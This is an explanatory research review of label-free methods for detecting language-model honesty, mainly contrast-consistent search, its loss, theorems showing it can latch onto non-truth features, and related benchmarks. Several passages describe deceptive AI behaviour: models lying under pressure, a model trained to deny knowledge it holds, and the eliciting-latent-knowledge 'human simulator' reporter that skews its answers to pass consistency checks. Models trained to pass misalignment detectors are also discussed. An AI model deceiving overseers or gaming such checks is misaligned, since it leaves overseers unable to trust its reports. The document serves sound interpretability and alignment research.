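# Label-free signals of model honesty and whether they survive training

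## What is a label-free signal of honesty, and how can training game it?

A label-free signal of honesty is a score for judging whether a language model answers correctly, or at least reports what its internal information supports, without using examples that someone has marked true or false. Researchers want such scores because they can't check a model's answers against known ones when nobody knows the answers. But a score that tracks honesty well can stop doing so once developers select or train models to score highly on it.

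The consistency of a model's forecasts is a clear example of a label-free signal, because it can be checked before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, generated 900 questions that resolve in 2028, so nobody can mark a model's answers as right or wrong before then. But if a model gives a 50% chance that Trump wins an election and a 70% chance that someone else does, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and we can tell without knowing who wins.

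Paleka and colleagues measured the misfit as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a question with forecast $p$ and its negation with forecast $q$, that profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right),$$

which is zero exactly when $p+q=1$. They then turned to questions with known outcomes and compared inconsistency with forecasting error. A check on conditional probabilities tracked error closely, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions built from news articles. The negation check managed 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly worse. And a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check perfectly while knowing nothing.

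Some of the simplest checks no longer help much in separating good forecasters from bad ones, because nearly every newer model passes them. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on checks such as not rating a bitcoin price above $220,000 as more likely than one above $200,000.

### Truth, belief and statement

Those checks are meant to measure correctness, which is different from honesty. Telling the two apart requires comparing what the model says with both the facts and what it internally represents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and as honest if it names the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the system has observed.

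Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When the linesmen get an offside call wrong and he repeats it, he is honest but wrong. Another referee is convinced that his linesmen take bribes, although they never err. If they correctly report a fair goal and he disallows it because he believes it was offside, he too is honest but wrong. To extend the example, suppose he still believes the goal was offside but allows it because the home crowd frightens him. His decision is then correct, but it is the opposite of what he believes.

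Tests of language models can easily confuse honesty with accuracy, since a model that knows more will look more honest on any test that only counts right answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two separately by asking each model about the same fact once in a situation that gave it a reason to lie and several times neutrally. If the neutral answers were consistent, they treated them as the model's belief, and they counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Those models are from early 2025 or before, so the figures are dated, but the reason for measuring accuracy and honesty separately still applies.

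Ren and colleagues' honesty score can be computed without knowing the true answers, because it compares a model's statements only with its own answers to neutral questions. But those questions may not reveal what the model actually represents. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give replies that fit a female user while denying, when asked directly, that it knew the user's gender. A test that inferred belief from direct questions would record the denial as the model's belief and score the model as honest.

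### Three families of signal

One response is to examine a language model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are long vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes such a vector and returns a number, such as the probability that the text is true. Researchers usually fit a probe on examples that someone has labeled true or false. Without labels, they need some other property to optimize the probe for.

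*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe that gives confident and opposite scores to "Yes" and "No" as answers to the same question. Agreement methods sample many answers to one question and score each by how often it recurs or how certain the model is of it. Coherence methods label a whole batch of statements at once, searching for the labeling in which the model can best predict each label from all the others. One such method is internal coherence maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025).

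None of these recipes refers to truth, let alone honesty. The hope is that the feature with these properties is truth, but *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain other features that stand out more strongly to the model. A model that fails a check by contradicting itself may also be handling negation poorly rather than being dishonest. In the experiments of *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models that had answered a question correctly changed their answer only 28.9–62.6% of the time when a negation called for a different one.

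Researchers still need labels, if only on a test set, to find out whether a signal works. Two measures are common. AUROC is the chance that the signal scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive outputs that a lie detector catches. It means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every output catches all the deceptive ones.

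### Reading, selecting and rewarding

How far to trust a good test result depends on what people go on to do with the signal.

They can read a fixed model. Burns and colleagues did this: they left the language model's weights alone and fitted a probe on top. (They ran the fit ten times and kept the run with the lowest label-free loss, but that is a choice among probes. The model underneath stayed the same.)

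They can select, using the score to pick one answer out of many, or one finished model out of several.

Developers can also reward the model during training. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's outputs gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often add KL regularization, a penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the one they started from. This limits how far the model drifts, whether toward honesty or toward anything else that scores well.

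Wen and colleagues used a label-free signal as a training reward. They had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model label 5,000 pairs of outputs by internal coherence, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant matched, on average, one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. Another reward model did the scoring, by rating the general quality of responses. The result is therefore good evidence that a label-free reward can train a useful assistant, but very little evidence about whether that assistant reports what it internally represents.

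An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, has a worked example of why the use matters so much. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models one after another from random ideas and keeps the first that passes, Bayes' rule gives

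$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%.$$

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The post assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, there is a misaligned model with similar weights that passes. Training then probably turns the failing model into the passing one, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%.

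The 50% follows from the setup. The 10% is a judgment about where training would go, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the test is easy to circumvent. The 50% could also be much lower in practice. With a base rate of 1% and a test that aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the developer's chance of getting an aligned model to about 2%. A commenter added that real training ideas probably succeed or fail together, so drawing again helps less than the example suggests. Real developers also look at which models scored well and try something similar next instead of drawing at random, so their selection process starts to resemble training.

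A test on a fixed model measures how often high scores and honesty go together in outputs produced before the score was used to select or reward them. Selection uses the same model but concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs, and the original test may have included few of these. Rewarding high scores changes the model, which can then produce kinds of output that the test never contained.

Paleka and colleagues found a mild version of this. After finding that consistency correlated with accuracy, they built a forecaster that asks a base model several related questions and adjusts the answers to fit one another. Consistency improved on the checks they adjusted for, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved. They did not train the model, but they warned that a model trained for consistency could game the measure. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the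 tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

A signal can also shift when training doesn't target it. After the reinforcement learning in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a forecasting model violated most consistency checks less, but its negation violations rose by 46%.

The forum reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to drawing a sharp line between training and validation, since ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment. On this view, developers should train on some proxies and hold others back, and the ones they hold back determine what they can still measure afterwards. That seems right, and it means that a developer who uses a label-free signal as a reward can no longer treat a high score on it as independent evidence.

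### Two reporters that pass the same checks

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) stated the problem precisely before most of these methods existed. It asks how to train a model to report facts that the model has worked out but its overseers cannot see. Its example is a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators in which an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Some sequences end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a convincing fake. To predict that picture, the predictor must reflect the tampering somewhere in its computation. So the designers attach a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

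This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. People are right about the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same loss. Their answers differ only when there is tampering that people can't detect, which is the case the designers needed the reporter for. If people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator fits the data better than the translator because it copies those mistakes.

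Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training strategy that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. It covers strategies that depend only on behavior, so it may not apply to signals read from activations. Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers does depend only on behavior, so it is not exempt.

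Christiano and colleagues considered whether consistency could tell the two reporters apart, and their appendix works through an example. In it, an action has some innocuous-looking feature, such as repeated access to one location in memory, that in fact brings a 49% chance of corrupting the camera. The vault also has a 1% chance of really stopping the thief, so the predictor assigns about a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe. People don't know the mechanism, and think tampering and a real defense are equally likely, at 1% each.

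If a diamond looks safe half the time, a human simulator might report tampering in 25% of cases, a real defense in 25%, and almost never both. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no such negative correlation. An overseer who penalizes strange correlations would therefore favor the direct translator, without knowing what happened to the diamond in any single case. This penalty uses a label-free signal in training.

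Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that plays the "look consistent game". It starts with the human simulator's answers, finds where these would produce a suspicious correlation, and shifts them the other way while keeping its predictions about the camera unchanged. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

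A penalty on computation could still favor honesty if cheating took far more computation than honest translation. But cheating depends mostly on how people see the world. If the predictor's model is, say, a trillion times larger than the human one, the reporter could find people's errors with a model only twice the size of theirs, and cheating would take less computation than translating.

They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage. They also look for training strategies that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible to count. The Alignment Research Center's later *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* traced the problem to the different sources of coherence. Working sensors give coherent readings because the world is coherent, while skillful tampering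 gives coherent readings because someone designed the fiction to look that way. The center hoped to distinguish these two mechanisms inside the predictor, since the readings themselves may look the same.

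## How does contrast-consistent search look for truth without labels?

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that would work even in the worst case. Burns and colleagues took on an easier, empirical version of the problem, which was to answer a set of yes-no questions correctly using only an existing language model's activations, without an answer key. Their method, CCS, relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. It also assumes that few features other than truth satisfy this constraint.

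### From questions to scores

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair of texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". Any two mutually exclusive answers will work. For example, the review "I loved this movie." is labeled positive in one text and negative in the other. The language model processes both texts, and CCS records the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), usually in the last layer. This gives two vectors, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

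The vectors differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true while the other is false. CCS tries to remove the first difference by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" vectors, $\mu^+$, from each "Yes" vector, and the average of all the "No" vectors, $\mu^-$, from each "No" vector:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+)=\phi(x^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x^-)=\phi(x^-)-\mu^-.$$

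In a simplified example, activations have only one dimension. Ending in "Yes" adds 5, ending in "No" adds 2, and being true adds 1. The "Yes" texts are then at 6 when true and 5 when false, and the "No" texts are at 3 and 2. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the two groups average 5.5 and 2.5. Subtracting each group's average puts every true text at +0.5 and every false one at −0.5, whichever word it ends in.

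But if the right answer were always "Yes", all the "Yes" texts would be at 6 and all the "No" texts at 2, so the subtraction would put everything at zero and remove the truth signal along with the effect of the wording. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the right answers in every dataset, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that all of their experiments used balanced data, so CCS may depend on labels more than it appears to.

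The next step is a linear probe, which turns each adjusted vector into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(x)=\sigma\left(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x)+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction in activation space, $b$ shifts the threshold, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The score is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Since $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ should then both be the probability that the answer is "Yes", CCS averages them and answers "Yes" if the average is above 0.5. For example, scores of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so CCS answers "Yes".

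### The two terms of the loss

CCS chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize a loss that contains no labels. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two scores of a pair, the loss for that pair is

$$L=\underbrace{\left(p^+-(1-p^-)\right)^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}},$$

and CCS averages it over all the pairs. The consistency term is small when the two scores add up to 1. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is near 0.

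| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Both terms are needed because a probe that gives every answer 0.5 minimizes the consistency term, and a probe that gives every answer 0 minimizes the confidence term. These probes score worse on the sum of the terms than a probe that, for each question, gives one answer a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

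A probe that ignores its input gets its lowest loss, 0.2, by scoring everything 0.4. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, compared CCS probes with this baseline and found that they sometimes had a higher loss on questions held out from the fitting. They often scored "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, with high confidence. Their answers could still be right, because CCS averages the "Yes" score with one minus the "No" score. Scores of 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" break the negation rule badly, with a loss of about 1.53, but the average is 0.525, so the answer is "Yes". High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found something that respects negation on new questions. Burns replied that the split between training and test questions matters less for a method without labels, since users can fit the probe on the questions they want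 answered.

### Which end means true?

A probe that gives 0.9 to every true text and 0.1 to every false one has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse, because in both cases each pair contains one 0.9 and one 0.1. So CCS can at most divide the texts into two groups, and something else has to determine which group is true.

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of the probe's output meant "true". They computed the accuracy both ways round and reported the higher figure, so a probe that got 20% of the answers right counted as 80% accurate. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) does much the same, choosing the orientation with the higher AUROC. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it raises the score that a worthless probe would get. Roger tested untrained probes with random directions,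 and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors fivefold, which is fair, but Roger's result does mean that 50% is the wrong baseline.

The same problem arises when ranking items. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapted the CCS loss to put items in order, for example countries by size. The probes did at least as well as asking the model for the ranking, but a reversed ranking satisfies the loss equally well.

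An appendix by Burns and colleagues describes a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without labels. If the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "The moon is bigger than the sun" in the other, and the division is right, then exactly one of the sentences is true. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false sentence, and whichever group the probe assigns it to is the false one. Joining them with "or" gives a sentence that must be true. Burns and colleagues described this only in principle. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, later used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

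The trick needs a probe that also works on compound sentences. *CCS on compound sentences*, a forum experiment, tested this on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Llama 3, probes fitted to single answers were 75.9% accurate on single answers, 75.0% on answers joined by "and", and only 61.0% on answers joined by "or", where random probes reached 55.1%. The post suggests that accuracy fell on "or" because the word can mean either "at least one" or "exactly one". The "and" version looks usable, since the user needs just one bit and can take a vote over many joined sentences. However, the averages used in the mean subtraction have to come from an ordinary mix of sentences. The joined sentences in the vote should all be false, so subtracting their own average would erase what the user wants to see.

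### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, small and old by today's standards, on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They mainly compared contrast-consistent search with calibrated zero-shot answering, which asks the model directly and takes the more probable answer, with the threshold shifted so that each answer comes up half the time. They also fitted a probe with labels, as a ceiling. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for the other five and includes principal component analysis, a simpler method discussed below.

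| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat asking the model directly by four points on average, but more than half of that gain came from T5, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much from prompt to prompt as the accuracy of direct questioning. CCS scored 12.5 points below the probe trained with labels, which shows that the activations held a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS missed.

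Two further results suggest that CCS was detecting something more general than a quirk of each dataset. Burns and colleagues fitted a probe only to Amazon product reviews and applied it across the datasets, where it averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than fitting a new probe for each. They also ran a version of DeBERTa with the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text instead of at the end, a format that should have made its outputs nearly useless. CCS still classified 93.7% of the Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

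Burns and colleagues came closest to testing honesty when they added a misleading prefix to each question. The prefix was a series of other questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the bad answers while still representing the correct ones. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

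This result gives less support than people often claim for the idea that CCS can recover a model's knowledge when its outputs contradict it. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so the result is mainly about UnifiedQA. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, which suggests that the odd format, rather than the falsehoods, may have been the cause. With the prefix, UnifiedQA's most probable outputs for film reviews included many numbers, apparently because several answers in the prefix contained numbers. CCS also stayed accurate only with activations from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the question. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

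The prefix experiment shows that a probe can stay correct when something disrupts the model's outputs. It doesn't test a model that knows the answer but gives a different one to gain something. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no existing setup for testing active deception. They also said that CCS works only if the model can evaluate whether the text is true and actually does so while processing it.

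### How much work does the loss do?

Burns and colleagues came close to CCS's accuracy with two methods that don't use its loss, the part of CCS that encodes the logic of negation. The first takes the difference $\tilde\phi(x^+)-\tilde\phi(x^-)$ for each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most. It then classifies each question by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy. The second, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%. CCS averaged 71.2%, so both methods reached over 98% of its accuracy. The numbers in an earlier version of the paper work out to 97% and 98%.

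Those percentages slightly overstate how well the alternatives do, because random guessing would get 70% of CCS's accuracy. PCA still recovers about 95% of CCS's accuracy above 50%. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) concluded that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that the consistency loss may not matter much.

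The algebra makes this less surprising. For a direction $\theta$, let $a_i$ and $c_i$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" vectors of pair $i$ along it. PCA looks for the direction that maximizes

$$\sum_i(a_i-c_i)^2=\sum_i a_i^2+\sum_i c_i^2-2\sum_i a_ic_i.$$

The first two sums are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last is large when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. So PCA contains rough versions of both CCS terms. The two texts in a pair are also almost identical apart from their final word, and the mean subtraction accounts for this difference. The remaining variation is mostly in which text is true, provided that nothing else in the dataset changes with the answer.

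### An exact solution

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested what each term in the loss contributes. They used activations from the middle of Llama 2 7B and ran every probe from 30 random starting points. On IMDB film reviews, full CCS averaged 87%. It averaged 81% with the confidence term alone, but only 60% with the consistency term alone.

The confidence term is meant to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem instead blocked that answer by forcing $\theta$ to have length one and removing directions in which the data don't vary at all. The consistency-only probe got no better (58%), because many directions remain in which the data vary only slightly. Along such a direction every text scores close to 0.5, so the scores of each pair add up to about 1 whether or not the direction has anything to do with truth. The confidence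 term steers the probe away from these directions and toward those with high variance. This works when truth is salient, but it also biases CCS against truth when something else varies more.

They therefore argue that what matters is consistency relative to how much the data vary along the direction. One version of their method simply drops the two variance sums from the PCA formula and maximizes what is left,

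$$-2\sum_i a_ic_i,$$

over directions of length one. A pair at 2 and −2 contributes 8. A pair at 0.1 and −0.1 is just as consistent but contributes only 0.02, and a pair at 2 and 2 contributes −8. Maximizing this sum is an eigenvalue problem: the candidates are the directions that satisfy

$$M\theta=\lambda\theta,\qquad M=-\sum_i\left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\tilde\phi(x_i^-)^\top+\tilde\phi(x_i^-)\tilde\phi(x_i^+)^\top\right),$$

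and the best is the one with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, which equals the sum above. A computer can solve this directly, so there is no random starting point and no luck.

On some datasets, the accuracy of CCS depended heavily on its random starting point. CCS reached 99% from every start on statements about cities, but on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, one set of 30 runs ranged from 49% to 90%. Roger found that different starts led to roughly the same direction, but he used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels scored at least 90%, so the two findings are compatible.

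The exact solution matched CCS almost perfectly on datasets where CCS was reliable. On datasets where CCS was erratic, it scored between CCS's best and worst runs, with 82% on SNLI but only 53% on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. So the reformulation removes the dependence on random starts but doesn't ensure that the solution separates true statements from false ones.

Schouten and Bloem also show where PCA fails. They took activations both at the answer and at the period after it. At the answer, PCA was usually as good as CCS. At the period, it dropped to 51% on the cities statements and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the exact solution got 99% and 93%. PCA still found truth there, but as the second component, behind some feature that varied more. PCA's success in 2022 thus depended partly on reading the activations at a place where truth was the most salient difference, and the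 consistency requirement helps in places where it is not.

The eigenvalues show how many directions satisfy the requirement well. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is much larger than the others. On COPA, two stand out, and on SNLI they decline gradually. CCS was generally least reliable on the datasets with the flattest eigenvalues, so flat eigenvalues are a warning sign that can be checked without labels.

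Schouten and Bloem looked more closely at COPA, where one item says that a host served dinner to his guests and asks which effect is more likely, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The options differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, and the top direction followed pleasantness. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run (68%). But the eigenvalues didn't indicate that the second direction was the one about truth. Schouten and Bloem identified it by reading examples and checking against the labels.

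Roger had studied the same problem by repeatedly fitting a new CCS probe at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds on all the datasets together, accuracy had fallen only slightly. Burns asked whether the 20 probes might classify the texts in much the same way, in which case the choice among them would hardly matter, but on COPA it clearly does. Farquhar and colleagues proved that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss.

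### Negating the statement itself

CCS only compares "Yes" with "No" as answers to the same question, and doesn't test whether a probe that accepts a statement also rejects its negation. A model might represent a "No" answer and a negated statement quite differently. Schouten and Bloem added negated versions of the cities statements and found three separate directions: one for whether the whole sentence is true, one for whether it would be true without the "not", and one for whether it contains a "not". A probe fitted only to sentences without negation cannot distinguish the first two.

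Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built a test for this. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, either by adding or removing "not" or by writing a separate opposing claim, as with "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement gets a "Yes" and a "No", so the probe produces four scores per pair. Writing $p$ for the safe statement's scores and $\bar p$ for the harmful one's, their contradiction index is

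$$\text{CI}=p^+\bar p^++p^-\bar p^-.$$

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and "No" the remainder, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20. If it accepts both statements, giving "Yes" 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77. If it gives every answer 0.5, the index is 0.5.

A second measure, polar consistency, compares the score for "Yes" to one statement with the score for "No" to the other. It squares the two gaps, averages them, and makes the result negative if the "Yes" scores favor one statement and the "No" scores favor the other. Zero is ideal, but a probe that gives everything 0.5 also gets zero, so the contradiction index is also needed.

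They ran the test on every layer of 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. CCS told harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this shifted the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.07 for switching between negated and reworded pairs. The probes evidently responded much more to the negation than to the exact wording. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, also gave steadier and less contradictory scores.

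Sadiekh and colleagues read this as evidence that CCS can reveal coherent beliefs inside a model, but their results give some reason for caution. For the larger models, they report a median contradiction index of 0.41 at separation accuracies of 75% or more, which is closer to the 0.5 of an uninformative probe than to the 0.20 of the clear case. They also used labels to decide which models were accurate enough to include in the control. Those labels record whether a statement is harmful, not whether it is false or whether the model believes it, so a probe that sorted sentences by how offensive they sound could do well on many of these pairs.

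## Does logical consistency single out what the model knows?

CCS can find truth only if few other features also give confident, opposite scores to the two halves of a contrast pair. The CCS loss gives no reason to expect this. Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any way of sorting the questions into "Yes" and "No", however arbitrary, some probe sorts them that way and has the lowest possible loss.

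### Two theorems

The first theorem starts from a function $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for any reason or for none. Define a probe that scores the "Yes" text of a question at $h$ and the "No" text at $1-h$. Substituting these scores into the consistency and confidence terms of the CCS loss gives

$$\left(h-(1-(1-h))\right)^2=(h-h)^2=0,\qquad \min(h,1-h)^2=0.$$

The confidence term is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. CCS then averages the "Yes" score with one minus the "No" score, which gives $h$. The probe therefore answers "Yes" exactly when $h$ is 1.

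For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't.

| Question | Right answer | $h$ | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | No |
| Is the moon bigger than the sun? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | No |
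| Can penguins fly? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | Yes |

This probe has zero loss but gets half the answers wrong. Four questions have 16 possible patterns of answers, and each pattern can be produced by a probe with zero loss.

A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches them. The second theorem therefore covers probes with any scores. It uses a slightly different loss, because the original confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues made it symmetric:

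$$\min(p^+,\;p^-,\;1-p^+,\;1-p^-)^2.$$

We can convert any probe into one that answers according to any target pattern $g$ and has the same loss. On each question where the probe's answer differs from $g$, we replace each of its two scores with one minus that score. We leave its scores on the other questions unchanged.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", so it answers "Yes". Flipping the scores to 0.1 and 0.8 changes the answer to "No". In both cases, the sum of the scores is 0.1 away from 1 and the most extreme score is 0.1 away from 0 or 1, so the symmetric loss is 0.02. The original loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 after the flip, which is why the proof needs the correction.

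The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a linear probe could express it. A linear probe can fit almost any pattern when the activations have far more dimensions than the dataset has texts, but on a large dataset it can fit only patterns that correspond to some direction in the activations. So the theorems refute the argument that the CCS loss picks out truth by logic alone. Training might still find truth most of the time because of the model, the prompt or the optimizer, but only experiments can show whether it does.

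### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues planted rival features in the data to see what the unsupervised methods would find. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, on the 11-billion-parameter T5, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of T5. They used 50 random seeds per method on each model and reported every seed, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest loss.

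The first experiment used IMDb film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative" and then by a random word, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the others. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word. On Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS all classified sentiment well without the random words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews, as did many of the CCS runs, with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in the probe's starting parameters.

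The sentiment was still visible among the main directions of variation in the activations, but it was less prominent than the random word. A probe fitted with labels also did well, though this is weaker evidence because its accuracy was measured on its own training data. On DBpedia, however, where the task is to choose the topic of an encyclopedia entry, the right choice stood out more than the random word in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means still found it. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the random word than the other two models, although some CCS runs on it picked up the word too.

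It is odd that a linear probe can do this. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same score, which CCS penalizes heavily. To get a low loss, the probe has to give high scores to "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of the label and the random word, which a linear probe can't compute from those two features alone, so the model must already represent the combination along a separate direction.

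Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, concluded that Llama 2 13B represents XORs of features even when the combinations seem useless. He had expected his experiments to show the opposite. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of them negated, and trained probes with labels to detect XORs, such as whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained a "not", but not both. The probes were perfect or nearly so in every case he checked. They still worked after he subtracted the averages of the negated and unnegated statements separately, much as CCS does with "Yes" and "No" texts. A commenter who tried something similar on another model reached at most 75% accuracy, so it is unclear how general the result is.

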